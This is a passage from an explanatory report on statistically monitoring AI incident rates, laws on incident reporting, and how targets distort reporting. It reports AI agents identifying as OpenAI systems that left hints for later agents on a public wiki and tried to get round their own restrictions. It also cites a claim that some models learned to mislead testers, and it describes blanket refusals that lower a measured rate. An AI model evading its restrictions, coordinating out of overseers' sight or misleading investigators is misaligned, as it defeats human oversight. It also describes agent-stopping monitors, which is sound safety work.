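Real AI data can be too clustered for a Poisson model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed occasions when self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. After they allowed for mileage and a trend, the variance was about twice the Poisson value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, but close to it for Cruise and Zoox. A CUSUM therefore needs the same check for overdispersion as a u-chart.

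### Exponentially weighted averages

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running estimate of the current level that gives recent periods more weight:

$$Z_t = w\,Y_t + (1 - w)\,Z_{t-1}$$

With $w = 0.2$, the latest month counts for 20% of the average, the one before for 16%, and so on. For a stable Poisson series with mean $\mu_0$, the standard deviation of the average eventually settles at $\sqrt{w\mu_0/(2-w)}$. If $\mu_0 = 2$, that is 0.47, and the upper three-sigma limit is 3.4.

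Starting from 2, the EWMA for the series above reaches 3.43 in November and raises an alarm one month before the CUSUM. Neither method is faster in general. In simulations of Poisson counts, *A comparison of CUSUM, EWMA, and temporal scan statistics* (2010) found that the EWMA did better with small increases soon after monitoring began, and the CUSUM did better with large increases that came later.

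The EWMA is easier to interpret on a dashboard than the CUSUM because it estimates the incident rate in units that managers understand. When exposure changes, the analyst can smooth the difference between the observed and expected counts. The limit still assumes a known baseline and a roughly normal average, so setting it by simulation is safer when counts are small.

### Sequential probability ratio tests

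A CUSUM watches a system indefinitely. When a developer has a definite question to settle, such as whether a new release is acceptable, a sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. Abraham Wald developed it during the Second World War. It compares how likely the data are under a harmful rate and under the baseline rate. For Poisson counts the ratio is

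$$\Lambda = \rho^{N} e^{-(\rho - 1)\mu}$$

where $N$ is the number of incidents so far, $\mu$ is the number expected at the baseline rate, and $\rho$ is the increase to detect. Because $\mu$ grows with use, the test adjusts for exposure automatically.

The developer concludes that the rate is harmful when $\Lambda$ reaches $(1-\beta)/\alpha$ and accepts the baseline when it falls to $\beta/(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm and $\beta$ is the tolerated chance of missing a real increase. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\beta = 20\%$, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. Suppose the baseline predicts 10 incidents by a certain date and the developer is testing for a doubling. If 19 or more incidents have occurred by then, the developer concludes that the rate is harmful. If 12 or fewer have occurred, the developer accepts the baseline. With 13 to 18, the test continues.

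A CUSUM is essentially a repeated SPRT that restarts whenever the evidence favours the baseline. It shares the SPRT's main weakness, which is that the developer has to choose $\rho$. If a test is designed to detect a doubling and the rate has risen by only 25%, each month adds on average slightly more evidence for the baseline than for the harmful rate, so the SPRT will probably clear the release.

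#### The MaxSPRT in vaccine safety

Vaccine safety researchers need to watch for increases whose size they can't predict. The maximised SPRT, or MaxSPRT, uses whichever increase fits the data best:

$$LLR = \begin{cases} N\ln(N/\mu) - (N - \mu) & \text{if } N > \mu \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Choosing which size of increase to test for after seeing the data makes an alarm more likely, so the test needs a higher threshold, called the critical value. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that the analyst calculates this threshold before monitoring begins, using the acceptable chance of a false alarm, the number of times the data will be checked and the amount of data expected at each check. If the threshold is 3.5 and the baseline predicts 4 incidents, 10 incidents give a score of 3.2 and 11 give 4.1, so the eleventh incident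 triggers the alarm.

The developers of the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US network of healthcare records, chose SPRTs because they planned to test the data every week. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used the MaxSPRT for monthly checks. In a trial with records of about eight million insurance members, described in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the MaxSPRT detected the known harm of four out of five drugs and raised no signal for two drugs included as harmless controls.

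A sequential test corrects for repeated looks but not for a bad comparison. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the US team tried its system on two kinds of whooping-cough vaccine. The newer kind appeared to cause more seizures, though earlier studies had led the team to expect fewer. The recorded seizure rate had risen over the years, probably because the network was collecting more data, and this rise made the newer vaccine look worse. An AI developer that improves its logging between two model versions could make the same mistake.

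#### Late and revised labels

The correction for late reports divides the early count by the share of incidents reported so far. A sequential test can instead multiply the expected number by that share. If the baseline predicts 2 incidents a month but only 20% are reported within the month, the developer compares the early count with 0.4 incidents, then raises the expected number as the share grows.

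Revisions are harder to handle because the test may already have raised an alarm. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives an example of a vaccine study with two planned looks and a total false-alarm allowance of 5%, of which the first look may use up to half. Four patients have an adverse event. If the vaccine is harmless, each event has a one in three chance of falling in the risk period just after vaccination. All four do, which would happen by chance only 1.2% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. Later, one event turns out to have happened outside the risk period. Three or more of the four events would fall in the risk period by chance 11% of the time, which is more than twice the allowance for the whole study.

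They solve this by deciding in advance how many events might later drop out or change category, and setting thresholds that keep the chance of a false alarm within the allowance even if that many do. An AI developer could do the same if clinicians or engineers regularly overturn its grader's labels. These thresholds are stricter, so the developer needs more data to keep the same chance of detecting a real increase.

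Silva and Maro also distinguish two versions of the MaxSPRT for counts. The Poisson version treats the baseline as exact, while the conditional version allows for error in it. The conditional version is preferable when the historical group is less than five times as large as the group to be monitored.

### Tests valid at any stopping time

An SPRT or MaxSPRT usually follows a plan, but developers often check after a complaint, before a board meeting or because last week looked odd. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a claim, such as "the incident rate is no higher than its target". If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever the betting strategy or the time of leaving. An inequality proved by Jean Ville in 1939 gives

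$$P(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time}) \le \alpha$$

where $M_t$ is the wealth at time $t$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. *CELEUS* (2026) relies on the same guarantee to test language models round by round.

The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is an e-process. The guarantee holds even if the true rate varies, as long as it never exceeds the baseline or target in the formula. The developer can therefore use an e-process to test directly whether the rate is above the target.

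A guarantee this strong makes the test slower to detect late changes. In the monthly series above, an e-process for a doubling falls to 0.025 by the end of June, because the gambler loses money while the rate is normal. By December it has recovered only to 5.2, below the alarm level of 20. An e-process started in July would have reached 48 by November. Developers can reduce this delay by starting a new e-process every month and adding them together. If they raise an alarm when the sum reaches $A$, the average run length is at least $A$ months, but the limit on the probability of ever having a false alarm no longer applies.

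#### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. For an ordinary 95% interval, that probability applies to only one date.

If a chatbot has had 30 serious errors in ten months, the exact interval for a single analysis is 2.0 to 4.3 a month. A confidence sequence that averages over possible rates, with a prior mean of 3 a month, gives 1.6 to 5.0. This interval is about 50% wider, but the developer can update and publish it every day. If the whole interval ever lies above the target, the developer can conclude that the rate exceeds the target, however many times anyone has checked.

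#### Mixtures of possible increases

An e-process built for one size of increase has the same weakness as the SPRT. A mixture avoids this by averaging the likelihood ratios for many possible sizes, so that at least one should suit the increase that occurs.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, applied this idea to AI agents. For a deployment of up to $H$ tasks with a reference violation rate $p_0$, the monitor averages $H$ likelihood ratios, for rates spread evenly between $p_0$ and 1. It permanently stops the agent when the average reaches $1/\alpha$. For deployments of at least eight tasks, the number of violations above the reference level can't exceed

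$$\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\left(\ln\frac{H}{\alpha} + \frac{1-p_0}{4p_0}\right)} + 1$$

With a reference rate of 22.5% and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is about 22 extra violations in 100 tasks (0.22 per task) and 257 in 10,000 (0.03 per task). A monitor built for one fixed increase can miss a smaller one, so the excess can keep growing in proportion to the number of tasks.

Singh ran 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks each, under conditions designed to raise the violation rate:

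| | Violations per deployment |
|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.00 |
| Monitor for one fixed increase | 4.71 |
| Mixture monitor | 3.81 |

The two monitors differed by 0.90 violations, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 1.35. Neither raised an alarm in 48 control deployments at the normal rate, so the false-alarm chance could be as high as 6%.

Much of the 68% reduction in violations came from completing fewer tasks. The mixture monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks fell from 24.00 to 12.21. Violations per task fell by less, from 0.50 to 0.31. The study shows that the monitor can limit the number of violations in a deployment with a raised rate, though about half the tasks were left undone. The reference rate was also far above any plausible target for a serious harm. At one incident per million conversations, the same method would need vastly more data.

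#### Changes in the grader

An alarm may come from a change in the grader rather than in the system. Having the grader relabel a fixed set of examples can show which one changed, and Li turns this check into a sequential test. One e-process monitors the system, and another tracks the gap between the grader's scores on the fixed examples and human labels. If both raise alarms close together, the test attributes them to the grader.

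Li tested this on two real changes. When the grader was silently replaced by another version of Gemini, Google's language model, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. When a stricter prompt changed the grader's scores, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A Page–Hinkley test set to the same false-alarm allowance detected the new version in only 8% of runs. However, these tests used average quality scores, which are much easier to monitor than the labels for a rare incident.

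*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a similar check for hospitals, using a CUSUM or SPRT to monitor how often clinicians disagree with an AI grader. Other methods need fewer human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of human labels with a second model's judgements, which shortened the average time to an alarm in its experiments.

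The guarantees are weaker when the analyst has to estimate the probabilities in the likelihood ratio. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that estimates how a checking model's scores differ between correct and incorrect answers. Because the estimates come from a limited calibration sample, the false-alarm limit holds only with high probability. The limit may not hold at all if real use no longer resembles that sample.

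### Monitoring many categories

A developer that tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, each with a CUSUM that raises a false alarm every 412 months, will get a false alarm from one of them about every 21 months. Raising the limit on the chatbot's CUSUM by one point slightly more than doubles the time between false alarms and adds about a month to the time it takes to detect a change. Raising it from 6 to 10 in every category would bring the combined interval back to over 400 months, but a doubling of the incident rate in any category would take about ten months to detect instead of six.

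For e-processes, the simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the false-alarm allowance among the categories. With 20 categories and a total allowance of 5%, equal shares mean that each e-process must reach 400 instead of 20 to raise an alarm. The developer can instead give half of the allowance to the most serious harm and split the rest equally, which lowers the threshold for that category to 40 and raises it to 760 for each of the other 19.

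Adding the categories together is a poor alternative. If 20 categories each average 10 incidents a month and one of them doubles, the total rises from 200 to 210, an increase smaller than its standard deviation of 14. In practice, Li found that separate tests for each topic detected a mild deterioration confined to one topic, while a single test for all topics never did.

When a few false alarms are acceptable, the developer can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. Dolin and colleagues suggest two such methods for clinical AI. SAFFRON adjusts the threshold for each new test according to the results of earlier ones. The e-BH procedure uses e-values, such as the current values of several e-processes. It ranks $m$ of them from highest to lowest and finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th value is at least

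$$\frac{m}{\alpha j}$$

It then flags the top $j$ categories. Suppose the four highest values among 20 categories are 210, 150, 140 and 30. At a rate of 5%, the thresholds for the top four places are 400, 200, 133 and 100. The third value, 140, exceeds its threshold of 133, so the procedure flags the top three categories. Bonferroni would flag none, because its threshold is 400 for every category. The procedure works even if the categories rise and fall together, as they often do after a new release.

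A false discovery rate counts all alarms equally, so it makes most sense for common, mild failures, where an unnecessary investigation takes little work. A severe harm should have its own test and its own allowance for false alarms, so that its alarm doesn't depend on what happens in other categories.

### Choosing a method

A CUSUM adjusted for exposure is a sensible default for a harm with a few incidents a month and a well-measured baseline. An e-process or confidence sequence is better when the developer wants to state publicly that a rate is above or below its target, because the result is valid even if the developer kept checking until it got the answer it wanted. All the methods in the table need a correction if incidents cluster.

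| Method | Incident frequency | Baseline | Change it detects best | If labels arrive late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma u-chart | About ten or more per period | Long, stable record | Large, sudden rise | Wait until the period is complete |
| g- or t-chart | Less than one per period | Estimated from past gaps | Large fall in the rate | Recalculate the gaps, since a late incident splits one in two |
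| Poisson CUSUM | A few per period | Known, or estimated with a wider limit | Lasting rise of a chosen size | Scale the expected count to the labels received |
| CUSUM of gaps | Less than one per period | Known, or estimated with a wider limit | Lasting rise, at least a doubling | Recalculate from the late incident onwards |
| EWMA | A few or more per period | Known, or estimated with a wider limit | Small, lasting rise | Scale the expected count to the labels received |
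| SPRT | Any, given enough exposure | Known | Rise of a chosen size after one release | Count only exposure with final labels |
| MaxSPRT | Any, given enough exposure | Known; conditional version if estimated | Rise of unknown size within a planned period | Set stricter thresholds if labels may change |
| Mixture e-process or confidence sequence | Any, given enough exposure | Fixed target or known baseline | Rise of unknown size, with no fixed schedule of checks | Count only exposure with final labels |

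## What a missed target triggers, and how targets distort reporting

When monitoring turns up a problem, the right response depends on what exactly the organisation has found. An alert, a breach of the target and a single grave incident each call for something different:

| Finding | What it establishes | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The rate or its pattern is unusual | Investigate by a fixed deadline |
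| Statistically supported breach | The rate is above the target, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Repair, restrict or withdraw the system |
| Grave incident | A severe failure can happen and may happen again | Stop the affected function at once, whatever the rate |

A faulty grader, missing logs or a jump in use can cause an alert, so investigators should rule these out before anyone changes the system. ICAO stresses that crossing an alert level is not in itself a failure. The alert goes to managers, who may decide to do nothing. Organisations often send higher-level alerts to more senior managers and require faster action. ICAO adds that alert levels work best for purely technical systems, such as aircraft engines, and less well where people's behaviour affects the results. This limitation applies to chatbots because their incident rates depend on what users ask.

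A count above the allowance is not enough evidence of a breach. Suppose a developer allows 30 serious incidents a quarter, based on the earlier budget of 120 a year. Using exact 95% intervals, the developer can conclude that the underlying rate is too high if the count is 42 or more, and that it is low enough if the count is 19 or fewer. Counts from 20 to 41 support neither conclusion, so the developer has to decide in advance how to respond to them.

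If action requires proof of a breach, a system whose true rate is 30% above the target will escape action in about two quarters out of three. If the developer must instead prove compliance, it will be unable to do so in about six quarters out of ten for a system whose true rate is 30% below the target. Waiting for proof of a breach seems reasonable for mild failures, but for severe ones the developer should have to show that the rate is low enough, using several quarters of data if one is too few.

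The policy should also specify when a restriction ends. The quarter after a breach will tend to have a lower incident rate even if the repair did nothing, because of regression to the mean. Before lifting the restriction, the developer should test the repaired version using only its record since the repair.

Some incidents justify action without an estimate of their rate. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the company's handbook on keeping online services running, compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. Engineers fix a fault that sometimes stops profile pictures from loading while the app stays up, but taking the whole service down is appropriate if the app shows one user's private contacts to another.

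For the worst outcomes, a single incident is also strong statistical evidence that the target has been missed. If a system causes no more than one catastrophe in 100 years, the chance of one in its first year is at most about 1%. For less extreme harms, the developer should ask whether the fault can repeat. If the same request makes an agent delete a customer's database every time, the developer should act after the first deletion.

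### Error budgets

Software companies have a well-tested way of tying a numerical tolerance to a consequence. An error budget is the share of requests that may fail in a quarter before a service misses its reliability target. In Google's example, the target is to answer 99.999% of requests successfully, so the budget is 0.001%. A fault that makes 0.0002% of requests fail uses up a fifth of it. The policy works as follows:

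1. Product managers set the reliability target.
2. A monitoring system, which serves as a neutral third party, measures actual performance.
3. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains.
4. Once failures have used up the budget, releases stop for a time while engineers put more work into testing and resilience.

A gentler policy slows releases or rolls them back when the budget is nearly used up. Failures from outside causes, such as a network outage, also count against the budget.

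The policy settles a conflict that arises because managers judge developers on how quickly they release features and reliability engineers on stability. When the shared budget runs low, developers themselves ask for more testing, because they don't want to delay their next launch. Google points out that this works only if reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

#### Applying the policy to harm

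Harm to people is usually much rarer than failed requests, so chance has a larger relative effect on the count. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a target of 99.99% is allowed 250 errors a day, or nearly 23,000 a quarter. If errors are independent, chance moves the quarterly total by less than 1%. The chatbot with an allowance of 30 incidents would need a true rate about 25% below its target to keep unnecessary freezes to one quarter in twenty.

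A freeze on releases may also be the wrong remedy if the version in use is causing the harm, because it leaves that version in place and may delay the repair. The developer should instead restore the previous version or restrict the dangerous function, and any freeze should exempt safety fixes. The developer also needs to allow for delays in labeling incidents, because the budget may be used up long before this appears in the record.

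The main objection is ethical, because the people harmed by an AI system's failures are not the ones who gain from launching new features. Google doesn't want a service to exceed its reliability target by much, because the extra effort could have gone into new features. It values an improvement by the added revenue, so raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth $900 for a service that earns $1 million. A team that struggles to launch features may even loosen its target. These trade-offs are sensible when a failure means that someone has to reload a page, but when a failure means that a chatbot encourages suicide, preventing more failures than the target requires is not wasted effort.

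For frequent, mild failures such as wrong answers about opening hours, an AI developer could adopt the policy almost unchanged. For serious harm, it should keep the neutral measurement and the consequence agreed in advance, but treat the budget as a ceiling. It should investigate every incident, even when the total is below the ceiling, and the product team should not be able to raise the ceiling.

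### What the law requires

None of the laws below sets a maximum incident rate for AI systems. European medical device law comes closest to regulating incident trends, while the AI laws mostly require general monitoring or reports of individual incidents.

| Rule | Duty | Rate or method | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Report significant increases in non-serious incidents and expected side effects | Manufacturer fixes the expected frequency and the method in advance | Applies |
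| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor high-risk systems under a written plan | None | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report each serious incident involving a high-risk system | None | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | None | Applies |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Monitor models after release; track, report and correct serious incidents | No method of analysis | Voluntary |
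| California's SB 53 | Large developers report the gravest incidents | None | Applies |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers report the gravest incidents | None | From 2027 |

#### Trend reports for medical devices

Article 88 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires manufacturers to report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects, if these events could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable danger. Manufacturers report serious incidents individually under a separate article. To identify an increase, they compare against the frequency they described as foreseeable in the product's documentation. Their monitoring plan must state the statistical method and the observation period. National authorities can make their own assessment and order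 the manufacturer to act.

This is a good model for AI because it fixes the baseline and the method before the results are known. Its weakness is that the manufacturer chooses both. Suppose a device really causes 100 minor incidents a year, and its maker uses a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the documentation gives 100 as the foreseeable number, 118 incidents are a significant increase. If it gives 130, the maker doesn't have to report a trend until there are 150. A regulator that adopted this rule for chatbots would need to check the baseline as well as the test.

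#### The EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. Guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires companies to report each serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the gravest disruptions of critical infrastructure. Neither article requires companies to report the number of uses, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate an incident rate.

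The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter, but they have little to apply to until the definition takes effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two dates for incident reporting in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*.

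The same regulation added a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. Companies may not supply a system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's preamble sets a target for these safeguards but gives no figure. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output.

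Companies must already report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before then. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting these incidents. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, included questions about monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

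Developers can voluntarily follow the general-purpose code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to tracking, documenting, reporting and correcting serious incidents, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The code also requires monitoring after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the data.

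From 11 May to 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get round their own restrictions. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) gives four security researchers' count of 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. It can investigate the event, but nobody can calculate an incident rate from those numbers without knowing how many tasks the agents performed, which a system of individual reports leaves out.

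Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act's reporting duty covered an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but may not cover similar incidents in the future.

#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act cover only a few frontier developers. Mengesha and colleagues describe the reportable events as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and find no requirement to make the reports public. A lasting rise in bad medical advice from a chatbot would probably fall outside both laws, although it might injure more people than a single reportable event.

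Matias and Zhang (2026) add in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe what happens when people use them. Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build agents on these models.

### How targets corrupt the measure

A target gives the people who record incidents a reason to make the record look better instead of improving the system. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have an incentive to influence it. People can distort incident rates in four main ways.

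#### Narrower definitions

England's ambulance services once had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The government published ratings based partly on such targets, and managers could lose their jobs over poor ratings. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found "corrected" response times in a third of ambulance trusts. The share of emergency calls that a trust classed as life-threatening ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%. Real differences between areas are unlikely to explain all of that range, and a trust that classed fewer calls as life-threatening had fewer to reach within eight minutes.

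An AI developer has similar freedom when it decides which incidents are serious. If it recorded 100 serious incidents last year and now counts only those with proof that a user was injured, it may record 40 this year even if the chatbot's replies are just as harmful as before.

#### Discouraged reports

The clearest figures on missing reports come from workplace safety. *Organizational Injury Rate Underreporting* (Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti, 2008) compared the official injury logs of 38 contractors at a large American construction site with medical claims. Contractors whose workers felt that managers took safety seriously left 47% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 81% for contractors with a poor safety climate.

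If two contractors each had 100 eligible injuries, the one with better reporting would record 53 and the second would record 19. A client who compared the official rates would think the second contractor was 64% safer. The study covers a single site and doesn't isolate the effect of a target, but it shows that reporting can differ enough to reverse a ranking.

Pressure to keep the rate down is plausibly part of the cause, since clients use injury rates to choose contractors. In 2009, the US Congress's audit office surveyed health professionals who treat injured workers. More than a third said that employers or workers had pressed them to give insufficient treatment so that an injury wouldn't have to be recorded, a practice that directly harms the injured worker. Some workers also kept quiet about injuries because they feared being disciplined or losing a bonus tied to a low injury rate.

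AI developers that count incidents with automatic graders depend less on people's willingness to report. But staff still choose the grader's threshold, decide which flags to dismiss and report what they notice in their own work. ICAO warns that a target affects behaviour most when managers' pay depends on it, and that departments may argue over who is responsible instead of solving the problem.

#### Diluted exposure

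A developer can also lower the rate by adding harmless use. Suppose a chatbot causes 120 serious incidents in 2 billion conversations, or 6 per 100 million. Its developer then builds the same model into an email program, where it writes a billion one-line summaries, and counts each summary as a conversation. The rate falls to 4 per 100 million, although the number of incidents is the same and the chatbot is as dangerous as before. Ordinary growth in low-risk uses has the same effect, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Reporting a separate rate for each product, or a standardised rate, prevents this distortion.

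#### Blocked uses

The last route is to refuse the conversations in which incidents happen. A chatbot that ends every conversation mentioning self-harm can't give harmful advice about it, but it also can't direct anyone to a helpline. Some users will turn to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, whose incidents don't appear in the developer's figures.

Whether a bare refusal counts as an incident depends on the definition. Mengesha and colleagues' monitoring question about self-harm includes failure to discourage it, so a bare refusal could be an incident. If the definition covered only harmful instructions, refusing would lower the measured incident rate.

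Blocking is sometimes a real improvement rather than a distortion. An agent that can no longer delete a production database is safer, and its users may lose little. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs a second measure beside the incident rate, such as the share of legitimate requests the system refuses or the share of tasks it completes. Such a measure would have shown the main drawback of Singh's monitor for agents, which left about half the tasks undone.

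### Protecting the record

#### Fixed definitions and independent audits

The developer should publish its definitions, severity classes and unit of exposure before the period begins. If it changes one of them, it should recalculate past figures, as it would after changing the grader. People can still apply a fixed definition dishonestly, so someone outside the product team has to check individual cases.

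An auditor learns the most by checking cases that the team decided not to count. Suppose a grader raises 5,120 flags in a year, and staff confirm 120 as incidents and dismiss 5,000. The auditor rereads 300 of the dismissed flags at random and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the dismissals could still be wrong, which is 50 incidents, or over 40% of the published total. Rereading 3,000 without finding a mistake would lower that to about five incidents. The auditor also needs a sample of unflagged conversations, because incidents that a less sensitive grader misses never appear among the dismissed flags.

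Audits can fail to examine the most important choices. The accounting firm EY, for example, checked Meta's enforcement figures only against Meta's own criteria. Audits can also be rare and incomplete. In 2009, the US audit office found that the workplace safety regulator audited about 250 of some 130,000 worksites in high-hazard industries each year. Inspectors didn't always interview workers, although workers were the only source of information that the employer didn't control.

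#### Measuring the reporting itself

A falling incident rate is more believable if the effort to find incidents has stayed the same. To show this, the developer can publish the number of conversations it graded, the hours people spent reviewing them, and the number of reports from staff and users, including those that turned out to be trivial. None of these numbers should have its own target, for the reasons ICAO gives.

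Two independent ways of finding incidents also make it possible to estimate how many both have missed. If one finds $n_1$ incidents, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose a grader finds 60 incidents in a quarter, users report 40, and 24 are in both sets. The estimated total is 100, of which the developer knows about 76. In the next quarter the grader again finds 60, but users report only 30, with 18 in both sets. The estimate is still 100. User reports fell by 25% because users reported 30% of incidents instead of 40%, and the system is no safer. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious incidents, which is likely, but it still gives some warning when reporting declines.

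Aviation shows that high reporting rates are possible. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add information to another 7%. However, a bird strike is easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot, and pilots who report bird strikes seldom have to admit a mistake.

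#### Separating learning from punishment

People are less likely to report an incident to an organisation that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need opposite designs. They suggest separate systems, such as a voluntary one for learning and another that lets the public prompt an audit. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

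Matias and Zhang see the same conflict in the RAISE Act, which they believe gives some companies and people a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports cheaper to submit and setting strong standards for documenting conflicts of interest. They also warn that some AI models have learned in training to mislead testers and investigators, and say they know of no reliable solution.

How well these measures would work for AI is largely unknown. The construction study compares companies at a single point in time, and the estimate for wildlife collisions doesn't show which feature of the system produced the high rate. A developer could test this directly by planting a known number of artificial incidents among the conversations that its grader and staff review, without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If they find 45 of 50 before a target takes effect and 30 of 50 a year later,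 the record has become less complete, regardless of how the published rate has changed.
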